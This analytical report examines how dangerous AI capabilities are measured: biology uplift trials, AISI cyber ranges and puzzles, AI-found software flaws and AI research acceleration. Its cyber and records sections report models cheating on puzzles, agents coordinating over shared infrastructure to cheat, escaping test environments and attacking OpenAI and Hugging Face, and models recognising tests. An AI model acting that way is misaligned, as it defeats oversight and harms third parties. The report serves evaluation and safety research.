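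They point to the number of people with basic skills. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in the biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and about 7,500 students a year enter an international competition to engineer biological systems. These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because most of those students have teachers, and a person working in secret would not. The trial's cell-culture result is stronger evidence for their view. More than half the participants without models succeeded with no teacher, at a task Hong and colleagues had expected to be hard because it relies on skills people usually learn from a mentor.

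The length of the trial also limits what it can show about the barrier. Thirty-nine four-hour sessions add up to 156 hours, or roughly four weeks of full-time work. By SecureBio's estimates, that is enough time to learn manual techniques but perhaps not to learn to run a long procedure reliably. Someone who fails within 156 hours could still succeed after six months.

The two sides could settle part of the argument by finding out what went wrong for people like the 17. Jia and colleagues distinguish muscle memory from "weak" tacit knowledge, which experts could write down but usually haven't. Better text won't help much if participants lacked muscle memory, but a better model might help if they missed a problem that an expert would have spotted in a photograph. Forty percent of the people with models never uploaded an image, so the trial didn't test that kind of help very thoroughly. SecureBio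 co-wrote the reanalysis and also argued against the barrier, which is another reason for an independent group to classify the failures.

### The newest tests in system cards

No one appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models. The evidence in developers' system cards for new models comes mostly from written tests, computer-based tasks and experts' ratings of plans.

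Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with 0.22 for experts, according to Anthropic's September 2026 card for the model. It also scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long-form virology tasks, where Anthropic considers anything above 0.80 notable. These results bear on Anthropic's risk threshold for known weapons, which concerns people with basic technical training, the same sort of people who took part in the laboratory trial. Yet Anthropic finds it hard to say with full confidence whether the model passes that threshold. It treats the model as if it does and adds safeguards.

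People who worked with Mythos 5.1 found it less impressive than its scores. Biology experts gave it a median uplift rating of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, meaning that it saves an expert meaningful time. Anthropic also asked scientifically trained fellows to try the exercise, and reviewers found significant gaps in their plans. Users caught the model's errors if they knew how to challenge it, and otherwise carried them forward. Something similar happened with the wrong parts in the laboratory trial, which used AI about a year older.

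General training in biology may be enough to avoid some of this. In a harmless exercise on protecting a crop from disease, five biologists with doctorates each worked with a specialist in using language models. Two of the five were experts in plant disease, and graders couldn't reliably tell their plans from those of the other three.

Anthropic plans to drop one of its automated tests, in which a model designs DNA. The automatic marking can reject designs that might work and pass designs that would not, so the company doubts that scores are meaningful evidence that a design would work. This is a failure of construct validity, and adding more questions of the same kind would not fix it. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside commentary, encourages Anthropic to scale up its evaluations with human participants and to develop new tests for novel weapons.

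The November card for Mythos 5.2 shows that a model can improve on one outcome while still scoring low on another. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's results from a team exercise. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 with the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. But no report so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the model doesn't reach the threshold for novel weapons, and complains that the company hasn't made clear what score would reach it.

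OpenAI has added tests of skills that earlier cards mostly left out. According to Turner, GPT-6.2 Astra has to predict the results of 21 unpublished experiments by seven academics in one test and invent new methods for computational biology in another. Two experts in pandemic science also tried to get original ideas for threats from the model, and found it weak at combining known concepts in new ways. The simulated laboratory work described earlier assumes an advanced, well-equipped facility, and OpenAI has not yet decided how good a result would have to be to cause concern.

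### One category or several

A single biology score would have to combine results like these:

| Kind of work | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Written troubleshooting | Virology Capabilities Test, GPT-6.2 Astra | About 61%, against 21.6% for experts |
| Computational biology | Rebuilding published AI tools for biology, GPT-6.2 Astra | About 78% to 107% of published performance |
| Choosing the next experiment | 20 real laboratory decisions, five 2026 models | Best model met 40.8% of the criteria |
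| Laboratory work by novices | Active Site's trial, mid-2025 models | 5.2% completed the core workflow with models, 6.6% without |

The first two rows come from SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). The third comes from *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), a benchmark by the company Gamow Labs that is unrelated to the older LAB-Bench. Models received the records that a laboratory had at the time of a decision and had to decide what to do next. They interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. One-sentence hints showed that they often had the knowledge they needed. However, the marking follows the laboratory's actual decision, so a model could lose points for a different but reasonable choice.

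The percentages in the table don't prove that the rows measure separate abilities, because they are on different scales and a harder test gives lower scores even if it measures the same ability. Proving that the abilities are separate would require models to rank differently from one row to the next.

There is a little evidence that scores on different written tests can move in opposite directions. SecureBio found that GPT-6.2 Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on virology and human pathogens, but worse on molecular biology and highly specialised knowledge. The gain in virology was only about three percentage points, and two models from one developer can't establish a pattern. Knowledge and written troubleshooting could easily turn out to be one category.

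The case for separating written work from laboratory work is much stronger, because it rests on outcomes. Models of the same generation improved novices' answers by a factor of about 3.5 and their laboratory success by a factor of perhaps 1.4, though they may not have improved laboratory success at all. Design should also have its own test, because in the reanalysis 31 people failed at choices they made before starting the laboratory work. A general score for biological knowledge, or for troubleshooting an experiment already under way, might not have revealed that weakness.

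Hands-on execution is the least stable of the proposed categories. In *LabApprentice* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 wrote and ran the programs for laboratory robots and instruments while people worked at the bench. A user with such equipment needs less manual skill, so some of what now counts as hands-on work would become programming. A beginner without robots would gain nothing from this ability. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces a test of 100 routine tasks in interpreting raw laboratory data. This skill lies between written knowledge and manual work, and might be what a novice needs when an experiment fails.

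Testing every combination of model, user and task in a laboratory would be too slow. Vaccaro and colleagues propose using past trials to build a formula that forecasts uplift from several benchmark scores, so that developers need new trials only as spot checks or when the forecast is worrying. They would also require evidence that a harmless stand-in task predicts performance on similar tasks before anyone uses it to judge dangerous ones, for example an out-of-sample *R*² above 0.25 (a correlation of about 0.5). Building the formula requires a measured uplift for each of many models, and biology has nothing close to such a dataset yet.

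Researchers could start collecting the data by testing separate steps, which would require fewer participants. Detecting a doubling in the success rate from 30% to 60% takes about 45 people in each group, compared with about 350 for a doubling from 6.6%. Researchers could assign each participant one model, from a weak one to the strongest available, and have them attempt a harmless design task, a troubleshooting task and a routine laboratory procedure. If the models' scores on written tests predicted success at the first two tasks but not the third, biology would need at least two categories.

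## Cyber trials and simulated attacks: single tasks against whole operations

Researchers can test much more of a cyber attack than of a biological one, because cyber attacks happen entirely on computers. A model can repeatedly attempt a whole operation on a simulated network without harming anyone. Testers can check whether success at single tasks predicts success at a whole operation, and whether a model that attacks well on its own is also good at helping a person attack.

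### What each kind of test leaves out

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the most capable models, has tracked their cyber skills since 2023. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes how AISI moved from questioning models in a chat to testing them on hacking puzzles, and then on simulated networks.

Question-and-answer tests are easy to run, but they don't measure whether a model can carry out a task. A model can correctly explain a type of security flaw and still fail to find one in a real program.

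The puzzles are capture-the-flag challenges like those Google DeepMind used. AISI has 96 of them at four levels of difficulty, according to its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The easiest suit someone with technical skills but little knowledge of security, such as a data analyst, and the hardest call for a specialist with ten or more years' experience. They cover skills such as attacking websites, cryptography and taking programs apart to see how they work. But each puzzle is self-contained, so the model doesn't have to decide which machine to attack next or use what it learned on the last one. A captured flag also doesn't always show the intended skill, because models look for forbidden shortcuts. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models AISI checked did so.

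A cyber range is a simulated network on which a model can attempt a whole multi-step attack. AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a small company with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, from studying the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. A second range, "Cooling Tower", has seven steps and imitates an attack on an industrial control system. In both ranges, the model starts with access to the network, so it doesn't have to break in. Both contain weaknesses that AISI planted, nobody defends them, and a model isn't penalized for actions that would set off alarms.

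### People with chatbots

AISI also commissioned RAND to run a randomised trial, much like Active Site's trial in biology. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people worked on three attack chains, each a series of linked challenges that make up a whole attack. Half the participants could use models such as OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1.

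Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical skills. Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI as without it, and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast. Most estimates of uplift for whole chains were not statistically significant, and neither was the gain in speed.

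A trial of this size could easily miss a useful effect. If half the participants were novices and about half of those finished the easiest chain, the 95% margin of error on the novices' uplift would be about 22 points either way, more than the 18 points observed. The margin on the difference between novices and technical participants would be about 31 points, so the trial is only weak evidence that novices gain more.

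Novices gained most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, and suggest that AI gave beginners some basic skills, the motivation to continue, or both. Similarly, in the biology trial, people with models got further before failing than people without them, but no more of them finished. In both trials, averaging over all the steps would overstate how much AI helped with the whole operation.

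RAND's trial left the models' safeguards in place, whereas the biology trial ran models without their usual filters. Half the people with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those people needed three or more follow-ups. The trial therefore probably understates how much the models could have helped without safeguards.

### Models working alone

By May 2026 the best models had solved almost all of AISI's puzzles. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates how long a human expert would take to solve each puzzle, based on timing experts on more than a third of the puzzles. Six puzzles have estimates of eight hours or more, and the longest estimate is 12 hours.

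| Model, May 2026 | Six longest puzzles | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (later version) | Solved all six every time | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |
| GPT-5.5 | Solved five of six every time | 3 of 10 attempts | Not solved |

GPT-5.5 also solved the sixth puzzle every time once AISI removed a limit on computing. AISI normally summarises puzzle results as a time horizon, the length of task a model completes 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier model, had a horizon of 16 minutes. Without the computing limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon for them.

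Scores on puzzles and ranges differ partly because the chance of failure compounds over many steps. If an attack has 32 steps and a model has the same independent chance *p* of completing each one, its chance of finishing is *p*³². The model would finish 72% of the time if *p* is 99%, 52% if *p* is 98%, and 19% if *p* is 95%. Six puzzles can't distinguish a model that succeeds 95% of the time from one that succeeds 99% of the time, but the second would finish the attack almost four times as often.

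Real runs don't follow this formula exactly, because some steps are harder than others and a model can retry a step that fails. In April, an earlier version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps across all ten. The seven failed attempts must have averaged about 18 steps, which is more than halfway through.

Ten attempts per model are also too few for precise comparisons. If two equally good models made ten attempts each and succeeded nine times in total, the split would be six to three or more uneven about 37% of the time. The later version of Mythos Preview may therefore be no better at The Last Ones than GPT-5.5 or its own earlier version. Its three successes on Cooling Tower, which neither of the others solved, are somewhat better evidence of a difference.

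### The effect of the computing budget

When comparing results over time, AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens (the short pieces of text a model reads and writes) per puzzle. On the ranges, the limit is usually 100 million. The number of tokens roughly measures how much computing a run uses.

Models get further in simulated attacks when they can use more tokens. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 and found that each tenfold increase in the token budget added roughly the same number of steps. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. Claude Opus 4.6, the newest of the seven, averaged 9.8 steps of The Last Ones with 10 million tokens and, in AISI's later report, 16 with 100 million.

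A run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.6. If the trend continued, an attacker could spend about $850 and expect the model to complete around 22 steps, without knowing anything more about hacking. Repeated attempts also help, since a model that finishes an attack in 30% of runs has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent runs. On a real network, though, a failed attempt might alert the victim.

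A cyber score therefore means little unless the tester also reports the budget. The budget can affect comparisons between models, because AISI finds that newer models benefit more from high limits. A low limit makes results comparable from year to year but hides some of the improvement. For decisions about risk, it is sensible to test with the budget a serious attacker would spend.

### Where earlier models got stuck

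Cooling Tower was meant to test whether models could attack industrial equipment. But AISI found that the April version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part of the range, and The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5 did too. Neither model reached the industrial systems, so their failures are almost no evidence of their skill with those systems. A low "industrial attack" score based on these failures would lack construct validity.

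The reason a run stalls can also be unclear. GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, kept pace with Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones as far as step 11 and then stopped making progress. AISI points out that a model that stalls this way might lack the cyber skill for the next step or might be unable to keep a long plan going. The risk is different in each case, because a person could quite easily help a model past one difficult step but would have to supervise a model that keeps losing track of the plan.

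A model may stall partway through a simulated attack because it lacks one skill or because it plans poorly. To tell which, testers could start some runs just after the step where models stall. A model that then finishes lacked only one skill. Testers could also give the model the difficult step as a separate puzzle, with no long operation to manage. If it solves the puzzle but fails at the same step in the simulated attack, planning is probably the problem.

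### Whether puzzles and ranges rank models alike

Over a long period, newer models score higher on both kinds of test, so the two sets of scores are bound to correlate. Comparisons between models of similar strength are more useful, and AISI has published a few.

| Model | Puzzles | The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (April version) | Close to Claude Opus 4.6 | 22 steps on average, against 16 for Opus 4.6 |
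| GLM-5.2 | Level with Claude Opus 4.6 | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, an older model |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Level with Claude Opus 4.5 | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is older still |

The first row is based partly on UC Today, a trade publication, which pointed out that Mythos Preview did about as well as its rivals at several levels of puzzle but stood out on the range. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) mentions sceptics' similar argument that GPT-5.5 equals Mythos Preview on various cyber benchmarks. Results like these don't prove that ranges measure a separate ability, because models near the top of an easy test will have similar scores even if one is much stronger, and a harder test of the same ability would separate them.

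DeepSeek V4-Pro is better evidence, because its place in the order seems to change. It matched Opus 4.5 on the puzzles but fell behind Sonnet 4.5 on the range, even though Sonnet 4.5 was not among the best cyber models of its time. AISI has few ranges and considers them weaker evidence than the puzzles for this comparison. Still, the models that overtook GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on the range were all versions of Claude, which fits the second dimension that Epoch AI found in general benchmarks, where Claude models scored high because they did well at long agentic tasks.

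Tests by the security company Irregular also suggest that puzzles and whole operations give different information. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Single tasks: attacking networks | 94% | 100% |
| Single tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Single tasks: evading detection | 51% | 52% |
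| Ten multi-stage operations | 27% | 59% |
| Real software and hardware with no planted flaw | 15% | 38% |

The two models have similar scores in the first two rows, but GPT-6 Astra succeeded more than twice as often as the other model on multi-stage operations. The order of the models is the same, so for these two the puzzle scores would have predicted which was more dangerous but not by how much.

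Evasion is the only skill in the table that barely changed, which makes it a good candidate for its own category. The evidence is thin because the three skills had only 22 single tasks between them and both models come from one developer. But if the result holds up, an average cyber score would rise while one important part of an attack stayed as hard as before.

Irregular had also grouped the real systems by how hard it expected them to be. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14%, 15% and 17%. Neither solved any in the group expected to be hardest. Apart from that group, predicted difficulty was a poor guide to performance, which is a reason for caution about any category based on expected difficulty.

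### A hardened range

In August 2026, AISI reported that agents in one of its cyber tests had taken action against real people, and paused its riskiest cyber tests in response. On 1 October, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that most testing could resume, with tighter controls on internet access. AISI had allowed access because real attackers have it, so the new controls make the tests safer but somewhat less realistic.

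The most important result since then came on 1 December in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which describes a new range with stronger security and no planted route to the goal. The range, called Zero Energy, imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI told the models to gain administrator control of the research part of the network and gave them no other guidance.

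| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI's chief executive had expected the range to last much longer. AISI spent five months building it, and the models solved it on their first attempt. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. A puzzle with a known solution gives a model little opportunity to do this.

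Several things made the attack easier than it should have been. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that a configuration mistake also let the models reach internal systems from the start, almost as if they had already broken in. The next version will have separate tests that start outside and inside the network, so AISI can measure the break-in apart from what follows. Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that one of the usual Windows protections was off for technical reasons, and that the network was small, with no cloud services or real users. A small network has fewer ways in but is simpler to navigate.

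Both Astra models succeeded in every run on Zero Energy, so success rates can no longer separate them. Twelve successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true rate as low as about 74%, and 11 in 11 with a rate as low as about 72%. Only time and cost show a difference, so AISI will again need a harder test.

### The missing defenders

Zero Energy has software that detects and blocks some attacks automatically, but no security team watches the network and responds. AISI said in the spring that it was developing ranges with active defences, but it doesn't seem to have published results from one with live defenders yet. The existing ranges therefore can't show whether a model would stay hidden long enough to succeed.

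The length of an attack matters much more when defenders are watching. If they had a 5% chance of noticing an attacker in each hour, an attack lasting 15.4 hours, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra, would go unnoticed about 45% of the time. An attack lasting 42.6 hours, the median for GPT-6 Astra, would go unnoticed about 11% of the time. Two models with perfect scores on the undefended range would then differ by a factor of four in how often they escaped notice. If the faster model were also easier to detect in each hour, it could even be noticed more often than the slower one.

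Adding defenders makes a test harder to pass and its results harder to interpret. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in the RAND study *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, call for tests with active defenders but warn that they are complex and expensive and that the result depends on the defenders' skill. Defenders also have AI. A model's success rates against a weak team and a strong one are separate results, and testers would have to report both.

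### Helping a novice and acting alone

Sperisen and colleagues also gave the challenges from the RAND trial to AI agents. They used Claude Code, a program that lets a model run commands on a computer by itself, with Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agents solved every challenge, each in under an hour and for less than $20 in total. The researchers gave instructions that showed no real knowledge of hacking and intervened only when a process got stuck. People in the trial had up to eight hours, and almost all failed at the harder chains.

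The agents used models from 2026, while the people had chatbots from 2025. The agents could also run commands directly, while a chatbot user has to understand the advice and carry it out. Either difference could explain the gap in results, so the comparison doesn't show that acting alone and helping a person are separate capabilities. One agent also benefited from progress that a different model had left behind on the target.

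A better experiment would compare novices without AI, novices using a model as a chatbot, novices directing the same model as an agent, and the model alone. Repeating this with several models would show whether the models that do best alone also help people most. If they did, one cyber score could cover both uses. No published study seems to have made this comparison.

Until someone does, solo tests can answer part of the question about novices. If a model completes an operation from one plain instruction, a novice who can install it and get past its safeguards can probably do nearly as well by letting it run, so a separate trial with novices would add little. But a model that fails alone might still help a skilled attacker past the one step that was stopping them. AISI did not measure how much the agent would help a human attacker on Zero Energy, though Zorz reports that AISI thinks a person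 steering the agent could improve the results. Trials with people are therefore most useful for operations that models can't yet complete alone, and they are useful for skilled users as well as beginners.

This shortcut doesn't work in biology as long as a person still has to do the laboratory work.

Company thresholds already treat solo attacks and help for human attackers differently. OpenAI defines Critical cyber capability as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems "without human intervention", or as planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. A model that made experts far better attackers but always needed their guidance wouldn't meet that definition, however much harm it enabled. Solo ability also matters when there is no human attacker, as when a model hacks its way out of a test environment. That risk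 doesn't depend on how well the model helps people. This is a practical reason to report solo results separately, even if models rank in the same order on both uses.

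## Records of real use: software flaws, security incidents and the speed of AI research

Cyber ranges and laboratory trials are stand-ins for real harm. Records of real use come closer to it because they cover flaws in software people depend on, break-ins at real companies and changes in the speed of real research. They also avoid the growing problem that models can recognise tests. METR's *Notes*, a series of short research updates, includes a November 2026 study in which recent models were increasingly able to tell tests of alignment from tests of capability, often because something in the setting looked fake.

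But users choose which model to use, so a model may be credited with many discoveries only because skilled people chose it. Most failures also go unrecorded, such as when someone spends a week trying to break into a bank and then gives up.

### Flaws in a working system

For two weeks, AISI staff used several leading models to look for weaknesses in a staging copy of AISI's own research platform, which had the same defences as the live version but no real users or data. The models started with an ordinary researcher's access. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* reports that several of them found and exploited critical flaws that nobody had known about. One five-step route let an ordinary user reach other people's data. A model found it for under £150, and AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

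Earlier test scores had correctly suggested that the models could find real problems. AISI mostly chose models that were strong at cyber tasks, and it reports that all of them found something worth fixing. It also likens the five-step route to the skills its cyber ranges measure. But AISI says only that the models had different strengths and hasn't published results for each one, so readers can't check whether the models that did best on the ranges also did best on the real platform. Even with those results, comparing only strong models would tend to understate how well the scores predict real performance, because the scores would vary too little (a problem known as range restriction).

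The exercise also shows that counting serious reports can favour the less useful method. Having models read the source code produced the most reports marked "high" or "critical", but an experienced engineer found that many of these flaws were less serious than rated or impossible to exploit. Agents working inside the system, either alone or with a person approving each action, found the five-step route.

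A basic commercial alarm system detected none of the agents' activity, while a more advanced one flagged some of it. The same attack could therefore succeed against one company and fail against another, even if the model's ability is the same.

### Flaws across widely used software

METR's *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?* (2026) examines public records for effects of AI. The table shows its counts for four software makers or projects. cURL is a tool for transferring data, and OpenSSL is a library for encrypting it. The fourth column assumes that the pace so far in 2026 continues for the rest of the year.

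| Software | Flaws disclosed in 2025 | Flaws disclosed in 2026 | Yearly rate compared with 2025 | 2026 flaws credited to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8.3 times | 15 |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 10.9 times | 18 confirmed |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times | 37 |
| Microsoft | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times | 26 |

The timing suggests that AI caused much of the increase, but the credits don't confirm it. Only 1.3% of Microsoft's flaws have credits that mention AI, so either most finders don't say when they used it or something else is driving the rise. For cURL, 14 of the 15 credits name the finder's employer, an AI security company, but not the method. Spending also affects the counts. Anthropic alone pledged up to $100 million in model use for finding and fixing flaws, and a model that gets more use will find more flaws even if it is no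 better than its rivals.

Records of flaws also need to include severity. Of the 15 cURL flaws credited to AI, 12 were of low severity, compared with 10 of the other 21.

The security company VulnCheck found that the number of flaws known to have been exploited rose by only 10% in the first half of 2026, compared with the previous six months, while disclosures rose by 45%. The ratio of exploited to disclosed flaws therefore fell by about a quarter. Attackers may catch up, since exploitation often comes months or years after disclosure. For now, a test of a model's ability to find flaws could predict disclosures well but attacks badly, so a developer has to decide which of the two the test should predict.

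METR also collected seven public records of progress in algorithms, including the speed of training a small language model, the strength of the chess program Stockfish and the efficiency of file compression. None showed a clear acceleration, although AI contributed to two of them. A forecast based only on models' rising general scores would have missed this difference between finding flaws and improving algorithms. The difference supports separate categories, but only weakly, because people may have spent far more on hunting for flaws, and AI companies may be keeping their best algorithms secret.

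### Escapes from test environments

According to Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026), cyber benchmarks were arguably already "ringing alarm bells" before the Hugging Face breach in July 2026. Earlier models' high scores gave some warning that such an attack was possible, though OpenAI still underestimated the model involved. The scores didn't show that a model would attempt an attack to cheat on a test.

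There was a more specific warning in the weeks before the breach. According to a timeline cited by CSIS, OpenAI accidentally gave models in training some impossible tasks, and the models used shared infrastructure to coordinate and cheat. OpenAI found out when this caused an outage, fixed the immediate weaknesses and resumed training. Within days, agents had rebuilt their communication channel, which they later used in the attack on OpenAI and Hugging Face.

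One case can't establish that small incidents predict large ones better than test scores do, because nobody knows how many similar small incidents were not followed by large ones. A company that finds agents cheating and stops them has little reason to announce it.

Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, like OpenAI, had disclosed that its agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. AISI's pause in August also followed unwanted actions by agents in its own tests. These organisations all run demanding cyber tests on very capable models. A model that never takes such a test can't escape from one, so a simple list of escapes would partly reflect which models were tested most.

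### Software developers with and without AI

Observers of AI research can measure the outcome more directly by timing the work. METR first tried this in early 2025, in a randomised trial of 16 experienced programmers working on their own open-source projects, as Simon Willison's blog reported at the time. Tasks took them 19% longer when they could use AI (95% interval 2% to 39%). AI has improved greatly since then, so the result is now mainly of historical interest.

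METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. It randomly assigned each of more than 800 tasks to be done with or without AI. According to METR's February 2026 update, the returning programmers took 18% less time with AI (from 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more).

METR considers these results unreliable and thinks the true benefit was probably larger. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Others ran several agents at once, so they couldn't easily say how long any one task had taken.

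Suppose all of a programmer's tasks take the same time without AI, and AI halves the time for 40% of them and does nothing for the rest. AI would save 20% of the programmer's total time. But if the programmer withholds from the trial every task that AI would speed up, the trial will show no saving, even though METR assigned the submitted tasks at random.

### Why more code need not mean faster research

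Coding benchmarks usually count a solution as correct if it passes automated tests. When METR ran an agent on some tasks from its first trial, the code often passed all the tests but very rarely passed a manual review, according to METR's progress report for June to August 2025. A March 2026 study in METR's *Notes* found that the software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the passing solutions to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark based on real bugs.

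Benchmark scores therefore exaggerate how much usable work a model can do, but they can still be good predictors of it. If reviewers rejected half of every model's passing solutions, scores and usable work would correlate perfectly. The correlation falls only if the share of rejected work varies between models, for example because one developer trained its model harder to pass automatic tests.

Even good code may add little value. In its May 2026 survey of AI use, METR asked about value separately from speed, partly because people use AI for quick tasks they wouldn't otherwise have bothered with. Such tasks make the gain in speed look larger than the gain in useful results.

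Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. Kwa (2026), in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, argues that under standard economic assumptions this implies coding agents more than double what a researcher achieves, though he notes that others at METR disagree. Other assumptions give a lower figure. For example, if coding took half of a researcher's time and became eight times as fast, with nothing else changed, the researcher would work 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/8) ≈ 1.8 times as fast, and even instant coding would only double the researcher's speed.

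### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic's threshold for automated research depends on the company's overall rate of progress, so how much code its staff write is only indirect evidence. In 2026, METR staff tried to estimate that rate by working at Anthropic for 11 weeks, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 times or 3 times.

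The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's general capability index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. Since October 2025 it has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gives 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration is easier to see when unreleased models are included. Outsiders who track only public models could therefore miss it.

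METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If the rate is 1.9 times what it was, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7 times its earlier level (1 + 0.8 × 0.9), which is below Anthropic's factor of two. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in computing power isn't the explanation. New methods could still be part of it. When Epoch AI examined four measures of AI capability, three showed strong evidence of acceleration, apparently because of the arrival of reasoning models. A sudden rise in scores can therefore come from one good idea, whether people or AI came up with it.

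The estimate also has a weakness as a criterion because it consists of benchmark scores. If a test of AI research skill correlated with this index, the correlation would partly reflect agreement between tests, as when psychologists used one work sample to predict another. Describing progress as "twice as fast" also assumes that a one-point gain on the index represents the same improvement at every level. If points are easier to gain at the top, the index would rise faster even if research didn't speed up.

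Outsiders can't examine most of the other evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

### What earlier reports had said

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic relied partly on a staff survey to argue that there was very little risk of catastrophe from models automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion in its May 2026 review but found the evidence inadequate, because the survey was small and its questions were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no".

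In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of its report was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). In that version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it more likely too high than too low, but still thought it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speedup by a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

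METR thought the public version understated the acceleration and that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number, yet the public wording placed Anthropic clearly on one side of its threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, basing this on what it expected from future models "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

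Test scores couldn't have settled the matter. METR's pre-release assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 could draw on scores from 212 benchmarks, but it also relied on a questionnaire and an interview with a member of Anthropic's staff. METR's own tests were running out of hard tasks. When an earlier Mythos model came close to the tests' limit, The Decoder reported that only five of the 228 tasks in METR's main set would take a person 16 hours or more. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

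### Google DeepMind's different answer

In October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research at the company. AI was automating some parts of the work, but people remained involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reported that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. The new model scored above that trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

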